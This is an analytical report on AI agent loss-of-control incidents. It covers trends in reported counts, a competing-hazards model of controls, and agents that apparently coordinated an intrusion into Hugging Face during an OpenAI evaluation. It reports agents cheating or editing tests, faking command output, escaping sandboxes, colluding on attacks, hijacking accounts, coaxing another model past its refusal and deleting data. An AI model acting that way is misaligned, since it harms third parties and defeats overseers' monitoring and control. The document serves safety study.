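As explained in the first section, recorded incidents are the product of exposure, incidents per unit of use and the chance that each incident is recorded, so the growth factors of these three terms must multiply to 4.9. If the number of screened posts is a fair guide to how readily people report, recording accounts for a factor of 1.7, which leaves 2.9 for exposure and incidents per unit of use combined. If negative posts are the better guide, the remainder is about 3.8.

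That remainder still includes growth in agent use. Both comparison series measure discussion on X, and agent use could have grown tenfold while general complaints about AI hardly changed. The correction could also be too large, since some of the extra posts may exist only because agents misbehaved more. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method cannot supply the denominator, the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not.

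Even without that figure, we can calculate how fast use must have grown to explain the whole rise. The growth rates in the left column of this table are assumptions.

| Growth in agent use | Incidents per unit of use, if recording did not change | Incidents per unit of use, if recording grew 1.7 times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 times as many | 2.9 times as many |
| 2 times | 2.5 times as many | 1.4 times as many |
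| 2.9 times | 1.7 times as many | No change |
| 4.9 times | No change | 0.6 times as many |

The midpoints of the two periods are about four months apart, so growth of 2.9 times means about 30% a month. That would be fast for an established product but not for coding agents that winter. OpenClaw, released only in November 2025, features in both the most-posted incident and the highest-scoring one. Growth in use could plausibly account for most of the remainder, but this is a guess until someone publishes usage figures.

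Ezell and colleagues predicted in 2025 that incidents would increase because more people would deploy agents. Even if no agent gets worse, the chance that at least one fails rises with the number of agents.

The incident rate also depends on the unit of use. Suppose a thousand developers each ran an agent for one hour a day in October and three hours a day in February, and an hour's work went wrong equally often in both months. Daily incidents per developer would triple, even though the agents behaved no worse per hour. The potential harm from an hour of use can also change. An expert quoted by Common Dreams expected people to use these systems for "riskier and riskier real-world use cases", and an hour of work on a customer database can do more harm than an hour on a hobby website.

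Comparing incidents with the volume of discussion can give opposite answers for different trackers. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported that the OECD's incident count rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025. But as the first section noted, the OECD's incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while the Observatory's nearly tripled as a share of screened posts.

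### The months after March

Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported that the Observatory had counted more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 so far in 2026. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives the July figure as 306, an increase of 93.67% from June, which implies 158 incidents that month.

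July's 306 incidents come to 9.9 a day, about the same as the 10.0 a day the study found in February and March. The headline on the OECD's entry calls July's rise a "record surge", but it only brought incidents back to their late-winter level after a much quieter June. If growth of 47% a month had continued from March, July would have had about 2,000 incidents.

This comparison assumes that the Observatory still counts incidents as it did in the study. If it does, the June dip is informative, because the three terms of the identity do not change equally fast. It is very unlikely that people halved their use of agents between March and June, or that agents' behavior improved and then worsened again within weeks, but what people notice and post can change that quickly. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became public in July, and users who read about rogue agents that month were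 probably more likely to record misbehavior by their own. Changes in which models people used could also have contributed.

### Did the agents' behaviour change?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for a change in behaviour besides the ratio of 4.9 to 1.7. The rise coincided with the release of several models built for longer independent work, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex. They also found behaviour in ordinary use that researchers had previously documented mainly in experiments. Gemini, while restricted to planning, reportedly started a second agent that had permission to change files. An agent that had lost access to the chat service Discord took over another agent's account and kept posting. When Gemini refused to transcribe a YouTube video for Claude Code, Claude Code presented the job as help for people with hearing impairments,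 and Gemini complied.

These examples support the view that more capable agents misbehave in new ways, since a chatbot without tools cannot start a second agent, but they don't show how often this happens. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that reported incidents could be rising because agents have become more likely to scheme, but also because agents are more widely deployed, each agent is used more extensively, or what people report has changed. Headlines about their work suggest a less cautious position.

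More capable tools could also raise the count by making misbehaviour easier to document. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that makes an innocent explanation less likely. A chatbot's false statement is hard to tell from an ordinary mistake, and the prompt told Claude to treat it as one. A coding agent often leaves a log showing the user's order, the command that violated it and sometimes the agent's admission. If people moved from chatting with AI to delegating tasks to it, a larger share of incidents would pass the threshold even if incidents became no more common.

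According to Eastern Eye, software developers posted most of this year's cases, and developers were among the earliest to use agents heavily. The Observatory therefore picks up a boom in coding agents very well, but it probably misses most failures in hospitals, schools or government offices. Confidentiality keeps many professionals from posting. Shaffer Shane and colleagues are almost certainly right that the true number of incidents is higher than their count, but undercounting can create a rise only if the undercount shrinks.

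Posts that nobody can verify could explain some of the rise. Users can fake a screenshot or leave out the instruction that provoked the behaviour. Links to shared chats are harder to fake, but they do not capture most of what agents do on a computer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Those reports are useful as a group even though nobody can guarantee that each one is accurate.

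False reports probably explain the size of the count better than its growth. If a fixed 0.1% of screened posts were wrongly counted as incidents, there would be about 31 false incidents in the first month and 53 in the last. Removing them would leave 34 and 266 genuine incidents, a nearly eightfold rise instead of a 4.9-fold one. False reports could account for the increase only if fakes and exaggerations made up a growing share of posts. That could happen as the subject becomes fashionable. A yearly check of randomly chosen posts with the people who wrote them would detect it.

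Anthropic, OpenAI and Google know how many agent sessions they serve and how long those sessions last. Publishing these figures by model and month could settle more of the question. Sean McGregor, of the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that customers trust aviation because the government "knows on a per mile basis how safe it is to fly". Even with usage figures, researchers would need an estimate of how many incidents go unreported. A panel of developers who agreed to log every session would provide one.

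Tests avoid both difficulties by fixing the exposure in advance. In July the AI Security Institute ran advanced agents through a cybersecurity exercise, and in 10 of 122 runs (8%) they took unauthorised action against real projects or people. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading this as a failure rate for commercial products, because the testers allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards. But because the total number of runs is known, if the Institute repeated the same exercise with each new model, a clear change in the share would be evidence of a change in behaviour. An increase in posts on X cannot provide that evidence by itself.

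### Thirty incidents or 698

The number of agent incidents depends first on what counts as one. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022. They include unauthorised deletions of files and databases, cyber intrusions, financial transactions, and agents interfering with their shutdown controls. At its July pace, the Observatory would add 30 incidents in about three days.

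Several other tallies fall between the two. Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. It listed 59 cases on 30 October, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). The AI Incident Database covers every kind of AI system, but Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) announced fewer new records for May, June and July together than the Observatory counted in July alone.

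| Tally | Period | Number | What gets an event onto the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Control Observatory | October 2025 to March 2026 | 698 | Credible evidence on X that an AI system acted against its user's wishes or hid something |
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | 2022 to early September 2026 | 487 | A checked source for an agent failure, including demonstrations by researchers |
| AI Incident Database | New numbers, May to July 2026 | 148 | A report, usually in the news, of harm or a near miss from any AI system |
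| Manifold Security's ledger | July 2025 to September 2026 | 59 | A public report of a harmful action that the operator did not intend |
| METR's catalogue | Collected from early 2026 | 44 | Enough detail to show that an agent knowingly acted against its user's intention |
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | Since 2022 | 30 | An incident involving an autonomous agent |

The Observatory's incident count depends heavily on the score threshold. A minimum score of 6 would leave 182 of the 698 incidents, and a minimum of 7 would leave 30. It would help to know whether incidents scoring 7 or higher increased as quickly as the rest. If the fivefold rise came mostly from incidents with a score of 5, better screenshots and greater attention would be more likely explanations than increasingly strategic agents.

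The count depends just as much on what is treated as one incident. ITWeb also reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to external platforms. Counted separately, these cases would outnumber all the entries in the Vienna database, but a curator could reasonably record the whole disclosure as one incident. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) records the Observatory's entire July tally of more than 300 incidents as a single entry.

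Disclosure delays can distort a trend even when the definition stays the same. In Manifold's ledger, companies took a median of 70 days from the first harmful action to disclosure. The most recent two or three months of any such list will therefore show fewer incidents than occurred, and a real increase may first appear as a decline. Posts on X usually appear much sooner, which is a good reason to keep the Observatory running alongside the slower lists.

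Official definitions are likely to lead to another count of incidents. On 16 October the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for "control incidents". Eurasia Review describes these as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing them. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify. The treasury agent that gave away $270,000 probably would not, because a stranger had manipulated it. An OpenClaw agent in the Observatory's records that removed an Australian gym member from a waiting list, so that its own user could get into a morning class, probably would not qualify either, since few people would call that significant. If companies start reporting under this definition, their total will almost certainly be lower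 than the Observatory's, and joining the two series would show a fall in incidents that did not happen.

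## An audit of 22 incidents: how controls and the number of agents change the odds

Tests with a known number of runs give a rate, but that rate depends on both how often agents try something they should not and how often their surroundings let them succeed. An audit by a single researcher, published in September 2026, separates the two. The researcher read 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of agents, all from January 2025 to September 2026, and tried to describe them with one mathematical model.

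### What can happen at each attempt

The model treats a run as a series of attempts, where an attempt might be one command or one turn of a conversation. At each attempt, the agent finishes the task within its limits, stops safely (for example, by reporting that the task is impossible), causes an out-of-scope effect, or does none of these. Any of the first three outcomes ends the run. Otherwise the agent tries again, up to a maximum of K attempts. Statisticians call this a competing-hazards model because whichever ending comes first rules out the others, so an agent that finishes quickly has fewer chances to do damage.

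The chance of an out-of-scope effect at any one attempt, e, is a product:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope, and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. If the environment blocks the action, the run continues. In the PocketOS case, a was the chance that the agent would try to delete a volume nobody had asked it to touch. Once the agent had found the token, b was practically 1.

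Let s be the chance that the agent finishes at a given attempt and g the chance that it stops safely, and suppose that none of these chances changes during the run. The chance that the run ends at a given attempt is then h = s + g + e. The agent gets as far as attempt t with probability (1 − h)^(t − 1) and causes the effect there with probability e. Adding this up over K attempts gives F, the chance that the run ends in an out-of-scope effect:

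F = (e / h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

The first factor is the chance that a run ending in one of the three ways ends in an out-of-scope effect. The second is the chance that the run has ended in one of those ways by attempt K.

Suppose an agent has ten attempts. At each one it has a 6% chance of finishing, a 4% chance of stopping safely and a 10% chance of trying something out of scope, and nothing blocks it. Then e is 0.1, h is 0.2 and F is 0.446, so almost half of the runs end in an out-of-scope action even though the chance at each attempt is only 10%. If the operator adds a filter that blocks 85% of out-of-scope actions, e falls to 0.015 and F to 0.092. F falls by 79% rather than 85% because a blocked agent can try again.

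### Which control changes which number

The what-if test from the PocketOS case checks whether a control would have stopped an event. The model can also handle controls that work only some of the time, because each kind of control changes a different number. This table shows the effect of changing one number at a time in the invented example.

| Control | What it changes | Change in the example | F |
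|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 45% |
| Training or clearer instructions | a | Out-of-scope attempts fall from 10% to 5% | 27% |
| Narrow permissions and isolation | b | 85% of out-of-scope attempts fail | 9% |
| A limit on retries | K | Five attempts instead of ten | 34% |
| A way to stop and ask for help, or a monitor that halts the run | The competing endings | The chance of a safe halt rises from 4% to 14% per attempt | 32% |

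The percentages depend on invented inputs, so the order of the rows doesn't show which control is best. Some controls also reduce the amount of work finished. For example, cutting the attempts from ten to five lowers the share of runs that finish the task from 27% to 20%. Several experiments that changed one of these numbers while keeping others fixed give a better idea of what real controls achieve.

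#### Training and instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two sets of programming tasks to contradict the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests. On short tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time under the loosest of four prompts and 1% of the time under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On larger, more realistic tasks, a stricter prompt lowered its cheating only from 66% to 54%. These models date from 2025, and cheating on a test is less serious than breaking into a server, but the smaller effect on realistic tasks is a reason not to rely on a good prompt.

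An agent can also lose its instructions during a long task. Such tasks can produce more text than a model can take in, so the software around it periodically replaces the history with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated ordinary office and IT work in which some summaries left out what the agent was not allowed to do. In some runs an unauthorised action also became available late in the task, though the agent could always reach the goal by a permitted route. Runs without such an action had no violations, because b was zero by design. When one was available, agents took it in 9% of runs if the limits were still in view and in 55% if the summary had left them out.

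In ten other kinds of work, the rate was 62% without the limits and zero in 250 runs with them. A summary that kept the limits was as safe as the full history, so a simple fix is to keep the prohibitions word for word and shorten everything else. But the 9% shows that an agent can still ignore limits it can see. The experiment also undermines the assumption that *a* stays constant, since the software has more opportunities to drop a limit during a long run.

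The choice of model also makes a large difference. After the July incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and measured how often each model tried to attack a third party outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack on a third party |
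|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Because the exercises were the same, the differences come mostly from the models. The figures describe whole runs rather than single attempts, so they depend partly on the chance that an agent stopped or finished first. They may also make some models look better than they are. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the models behaved better or merely recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret too.

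Most models that held back mainly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, but Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's score of zero may therefore owe much to the difficulty of the exercise. This complicates the model's split between agent (a) and environment (b), because an agent that expects to fail may not try, and loosening its permissions would then raise a as well as b.

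#### Permissions and isolation

Security staff have the most direct control over b, through restrictions they already know. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under three levels of restriction. The strictest allowed connections only to listed internet addresses, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. The paper links these restrictions to entries in NIST SP 800-53, the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls, such as "boundary protection" and "least privilege". A crosswalk that records b could use those entries directly.

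In the invented example, the filter that blocks 85% of out-of-scope actions raises the share of finished tasks from 27% to 37%, because runs that would have ended in damage continue and sometimes succeed. Under the strictest real policy, however, every agent finished fewer tasks, with losses of 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and cost 16% to 167% more to run. Grok 4.5 had the smallest loss in success but the largest rise in cost. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because the policy forbade something they required.

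The extra failures were mostly runs that reached the time limit or produced wrong solutions. Few agents stopped early, possibly because they learned of the restrictions only through error messages. In the model's terms, tightening b lowered s but had little effect on g. This could matter for safety because an agent with no legitimate way to finish its task has only illegitimate ones left to try. If the filter in the invented example also makes the task impossible, F is 12% instead of 9%. If the agent then tries out-of-scope actions twice as often, F is 22%. That is still about half of the original 45%, so the restriction is worth having, but it works better if the agent is told what it cannot do and has somewhere to report the problem.

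#### Retries, stopping and monitors

Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents submit several solutions raised their average success on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and their cheating on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. Letting agents flag a task for a human and end the run had a much larger effect. It cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The auditor notes that this option may have raised g, lowered a, or both. Knowing which would help predict the option's effect elsewhere, though an operator who only wants less cheating doesn't need to know.

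The option to abandon a task also has to work. In one of the 22 incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task with the command meant for this, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. The agent tried to give up seven more times before the run ended in an out-of-scope effect. If a crosswalk coded this incident as an agent that would not stop, it would direct the operator to the wrong fix.

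A monitor adds another possible ending if it acts in time. One that reads the log the next day changes nothing in the formula, however accurate it is. Language models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short tasks but only 42% to 65% on larger ones.

### From one agent to a thousand

F is the risk in one run. If N agents each make one run, and what happens to one has no bearing on the others, the chance that none of them causes an out-of-scope effect is (1 − F)^N. The chance of at least one is therefore:

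1 − (1 − F)^N

The expected number of out-of-scope effects is simply N × F.

| F | N | Chance of at least one | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 1,000 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 0.0005 | 2,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 20,000 | Over 99.9% | 10 |

If an improvement halves the risk per run but the number of runs doubles, the expected number of incidents stays the same. Incidents will therefore become more frequent as more agents are deployed, unless F falls at least as fast as N grows. For the same reason, a firm's hundredth agent warrants the same controls as its first, even if the first 99 have caused no trouble.

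Small risks are also easy to miss in testing. If F is 0.001, a developer who tests an agent 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and a thousand customers can then find the problem within a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly addresses this by estimating how likely each test question is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if the behaviour never appears, and then extrapolating how high the highest of these probabilities will climb as the number of questions grows. When the method used 900 questions to forecast misuse across 90,000, its estimate was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is a wide margin, but the estimate is far better than treating zero failures in 900 tests as zero risk.

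#### When the agents are not independent

Agents in real use often share a model, a supplier or a configuration, so the formula above is only one case. Whatever the connection between them, if each has a risk of F, the chance of at least one out-of-scope effect must lie between these bounds:

F ≤ chance of at least one ≤ N × F (or 1, if N × F is larger)

The lower bound applies if the agents all fail together or not at all, and the upper bound applies if no two agents ever fail at the same time. For a thousand agents with an F of 0.001, the bounds are 0.1% and 100%, so without knowing how the agents are connected, we can infer almost nothing from F and N about the chance of a year with no failures.

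The expected number of out-of-scope effects is one in every case. If the thousand agents fail independently, more than five effects would be very unusual. If they all fail together, there are no effects 99.9% of the time and a thousand at once the other 0.1%. An intermediate case is a supplier updating the model that all the agents use. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the update is faulty and gives every agent an F of 0.01, and otherwise F is zero. The average F is still 0.001 and the expected number is still one, but the chance of at least one effect is 10%, and a faulty update produces about ten. Common-cause failure makes incidents rarer but larger, so a list covering only a few quiet years would not reveal the risk.

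The bounds take each agent's F as fixed. If agents help each other, F rises, and measurements of an agent working alone no longer apply.

AISI's exercise shows both problems. The overall figure of 10 runs in 122 hides large differences between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5 (21%). One was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and the other 44 runs had none. With a different mix of models, the overall rate could have been almost anywhere from zero to one in five. The runs were also not independent. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them.

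The estimated rate of incidents depends heavily on the choice of N, here the number of transcripts counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. The fourth was later found in transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, which gives four cases in 481 million, or one in 120 million. Only 9.2 million of these transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, and counting only those gives a rate of one in 2.3 million.

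All three rates are arithmetically correct, and the lowest is about 2,500 times smaller than the highest. The relevant N is the number of runs in which the agent could have done the same kind of damage, and nobody has published it. The four cases also share a cause, a misconfiguration that connected the agents to the internet in tests built by one outside firm.

### What the 22 incidents have in common

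The auditor coded each incident report for whether the task was possible within the agent's limits, whether the agent stopped, what allowed the effect to happen, and how many agents took part.

| Question | Finding in the 22 reports |
|---|---|
| Did the environment let an out-of-scope effect through? | Yes in 20; the other two were experiments designed to keep it inside a test system |
| Was internet access open where the agent should have been isolated? | Yes in 19, sometimes along with an exposed password or another error |
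| Did the agent stop? | 13 say it continued; 5 do not say; 4 are mixed |
| Could the agent have finished the task within its limits? | No in 6; unknown in 9 |
| Did several agents take part? | Yes in 7 |
| Where did it happen? | 12 in evaluations, 6 in internal tests, 3 in training or evaluation systems that reached public services, 1 in ordinary deployment |

The four mixed cases include Google's Gemini, which broke off each of three intrusions once it recognised that its target was real, and the version of Opus 4.6 with the faulty stop command. The 13 agents that continued did not necessarily choose to, because an agent with no way to stop can only keep trying until its attempts run out. Except in the Opus 4.6 case, the reports don't make clear whether the agent had a way to stop.

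Six of the 22 incidents involved impossible tasks, and this may be an undercount because the answer is unknown for nine others. There are other signs that impossible tasks are dangerous. Going by OpenAI's figures on the Hugging Face intrusion, agents coordinated out of scope about 47 times as often on tasks no model had solved. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that there was no permitted solution. AISI says agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed, so giving them only possible tasks would not have prevented the incident. Still, checking that a task can be done takes little effort, and few lists of controls for agents mention it.

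In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment let the effect through. This is not strong evidence for isolation, because events in which the environment blocked the agent rarely become incident reports. The audit would therefore have produced a figure near 22 regardless of how well isolation works. It also has no count of test environments that had open internet access but no incidents.

The sample also consists mostly of incidents that AI developers and their testers disclosed from their own tests, many of them cybersecurity exercises in which the agent's job was to break into something. Only one case comes from ordinary deployment, a production database deleted in July 2025, which matches the Replit incident. The audit omits PocketOS, although it falls within the period, and most of the accidents in the Agent Incident Registry. A car-rental firm choosing safeguards for its booking software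 would therefore learn more from the registry.

The dates don't show a trend either. The events cluster between April and July 2026, and the disclosures between July and September. Anthropic began reviewing its old tests because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and the fourth case Anthropic found dated from January. Part of the cluster is therefore due to one disclosure leading other companies to look for incidents.

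### Why a report of a success cannot reveal a or b

Two agents can have the same 1% chance per attempt of causing an out-of-scope effect for different reasons. One tries an out-of-scope action on half of its attempts, and its environment blocks 98% of those actions (0.5 × 0.02). The other tries one on 2% of its attempts, and its environment blocks half of them (0.02 × 0.5). After each has caused damage, the two incident reports could be identical, each describing an agent that tried an action it had no right to take and a system that allowed it.

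But the operators need different remedies. The first has a reckless agent behind a good barrier and should probably replace the agent before it finds the next gap. The second has a fairly careful agent behind a poor barrier and should repair the barrier. The blocked tries would show the difference, since the first agent fails on average 49 times for every success and the second only once. A report that begins with the successful action leaves out those failures, which are needed to tell a from b. What-if reasoning does not help either, because in both cases a more careful agent or a working barrier would have prevented the damage.

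Only 23 of the 102 evaluations distinguish blocked actions from completed ones, and 12 of those do so only partly. In one evaluation that the auditor found, an agent attempted a forbidden action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three, so the barrier failed in about one in eight of the runs where the agent tried. Counting only the successes would have made the agent look fairly well behaved.

Other gaps are as common. Of the 102 evaluations, 26 record safe stopping as a separate outcome. In most of the others, an agent that asks for help gets the same score as one that fails, or no score. Seventy-nine do not distinguish running out of attempts from failure. The evaluations measure attempts in 17 units, from a single tool call to a minute of time, so the per-attempt rates from two evaluations may not be comparable. The auditor concludes that none of the evaluations provides everything needed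 to estimate the whole model.

Replaying an incident is another way to estimate the odds. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the most serious AISI run many times from one point in its transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The comparison between models is useful because they all faced the same situation. The 83% doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would attack in ordinary work, since Anthropic was replaying a run that it already knew had gone wrong.

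The audit's numbers are less reliable than its mathematics. One author devised the model, chose the questions to suit it and coded the reports. A second coder, working blind, agreed with the author in 86% of incidents on whether several agents took part (a kappa of 0.74), in 77% on safe stopping (0.62) and in only 55% on whether the task was possible (0.33). They disagreed on that last question mostly because one of them inferred an answer where the other wrote "unknown". The count of six impossible tasks could easily have been four or eight, so a claim that impossible tasks cause incidents should rest on experiments such as ImpossibleBench instead.

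The auditor proposes that every incident report state whether the agent could have finished within its limits, whether it had a way to stop and used it, what let the effect through, how many agents took part, and when the event happened, was discovered and became public. These reports would answer most of the questions in the table above, but finding a or b would also require companies to count failed attempts. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep activity logs for investigators, and those logs could include this count. Railway, for example, could count the deletion requests that its API refuses.

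## The Hugging Face intrusion and failures that spread between agents

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audits 22 incidents and gives one row to the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. Fourteen of the other rows each describe a single agent. The Hugging Face row covers about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and divided up work, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into another company's systems. Calculations that treat agents as independent fail for a case like this.

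### What happened, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing such work. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and OpenAI meant to keep most agents apart from one another. But all the agents could reach the same internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it first to post messages to one another and then to reach the internet.

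| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a note on the service asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Agents' traffic brings the service down; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
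| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet and start a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents run commands inside Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

These dates come mostly from OpenAI's technical report. Other sources give different dates because they date different events. Bouke puts the incident in May, when the agents' messages began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* carries a Reuters report that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face users' accounts and tested the site from 13 May. The researchers who reviewed his evidence saw no sign that this led to a breach.

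Hugging Face's reconstruction runs from 9 July at 02:28 to 13 July at 14:14, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That window must include preparation, because Hugging Face puts the time spent inside its systems at roughly two and a half days, in a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. In OpenAI's log, Hugging Face's servers first returned internal data on 11 July at 04:38, 2.4 days before the last recorded action. So the best dates are 11 July for the breach and 12 May for the first use of the message board.

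Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several access keys. It found no tampering with the public models that users download. OpenAI later established that its agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

The companies made the connection almost by accident. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face access keys among files their agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those keys because its attacker had taken them.

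OpenAI's staff saw parts of the activity in May and June, so The Indian Express's statement that nobody realised for two months is slightly too harsh. In early July they repaired the weakness that the agents had used. But they treated it as a flaw in the service, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp what the agents' messages meant. Within two days of the rebuild, agents were online again by another route. A crosswalk should therefore record monitoring as present and the response as the control that failed.

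### What the agents did together

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' messages and some 1,300 transcripts over six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, one with an impossible task asked for help on a message board, and more than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents gave each other assignments, about a tenth of which came from a single agent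 while it was active. Some spoiled their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents wanted a passing score and had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks. But they wrongly expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it, and some searched Hugging Face for information about how it worked. OpenAI describes the intrusion as an attempt to find or steal solutions. If OpenAI is right, keeping solutions off other companies' servers would have removed most of the motive, but it would have made little difference if Wijk and colleagues are right.

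Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return internal data. After a second agent repeated this and posted the method, hundreds dropped other work to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They said they joined because it would help everyone cheat and because they wanted to help their "peers".

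Agents also faked the recorded output of commands in at least 96 transcripts. In METR's catalogue of 44 earlier incidents, no agent disabled a monitor or erased its logs, but these agents came closer to doing so. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the steps needed to set them up remained visible.

The investigators could not read all this material, so they used about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The count of 1,200 agents that used the board is probably more reliable than the count of 700 attackers, because OpenAI could find the board's users with a text search but had to judge what each agent was doing to count the attackers.

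### Where the ratio of 47 comes from

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Bouke turns these figures into a ratio. Let D be the number of tasks discussed:

share of the 198 unsolved tasks that agents discussed = 0.93 × D / 198

share of the other 700 tasks that agents discussed = 0.07 × D / 700

Dividing the first share by the second cancels D:

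(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board, though the ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51 because OpenAI rounded its percentages. Agents discussed at most 212 tasks, since 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones. They therefore discussed at most about 2% of the 700 solved tasks, a number unrelated to the 700 agents that joined the attack. One line of Bouke's derivation prints 0.97 in place of 0.07, but his result is correct.

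The ratio compares tasks, and OpenAI does not report how many agents worked on each, so an agent with an unsolved task was not necessarily 47 times as likely to join the board. "Unsolved" is also a rough stand-in for "impossible". ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks (270 to 360) are impossible by the intended method. If they are right, models must have received credit for some of those tasks by another method.

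Time may also explain part of the ratio, because agents with hard tasks work longer and have more chances to come across the board. As Bouke reads OpenAI's graph, participation rose from about zero at the three lowest reasoning-effort settings to about 7% at the highest. The choice of control depends little on whether a task was impossible or just very hard, because in both cases the agent was stuck and kept going.

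### Giving agents a way to stop

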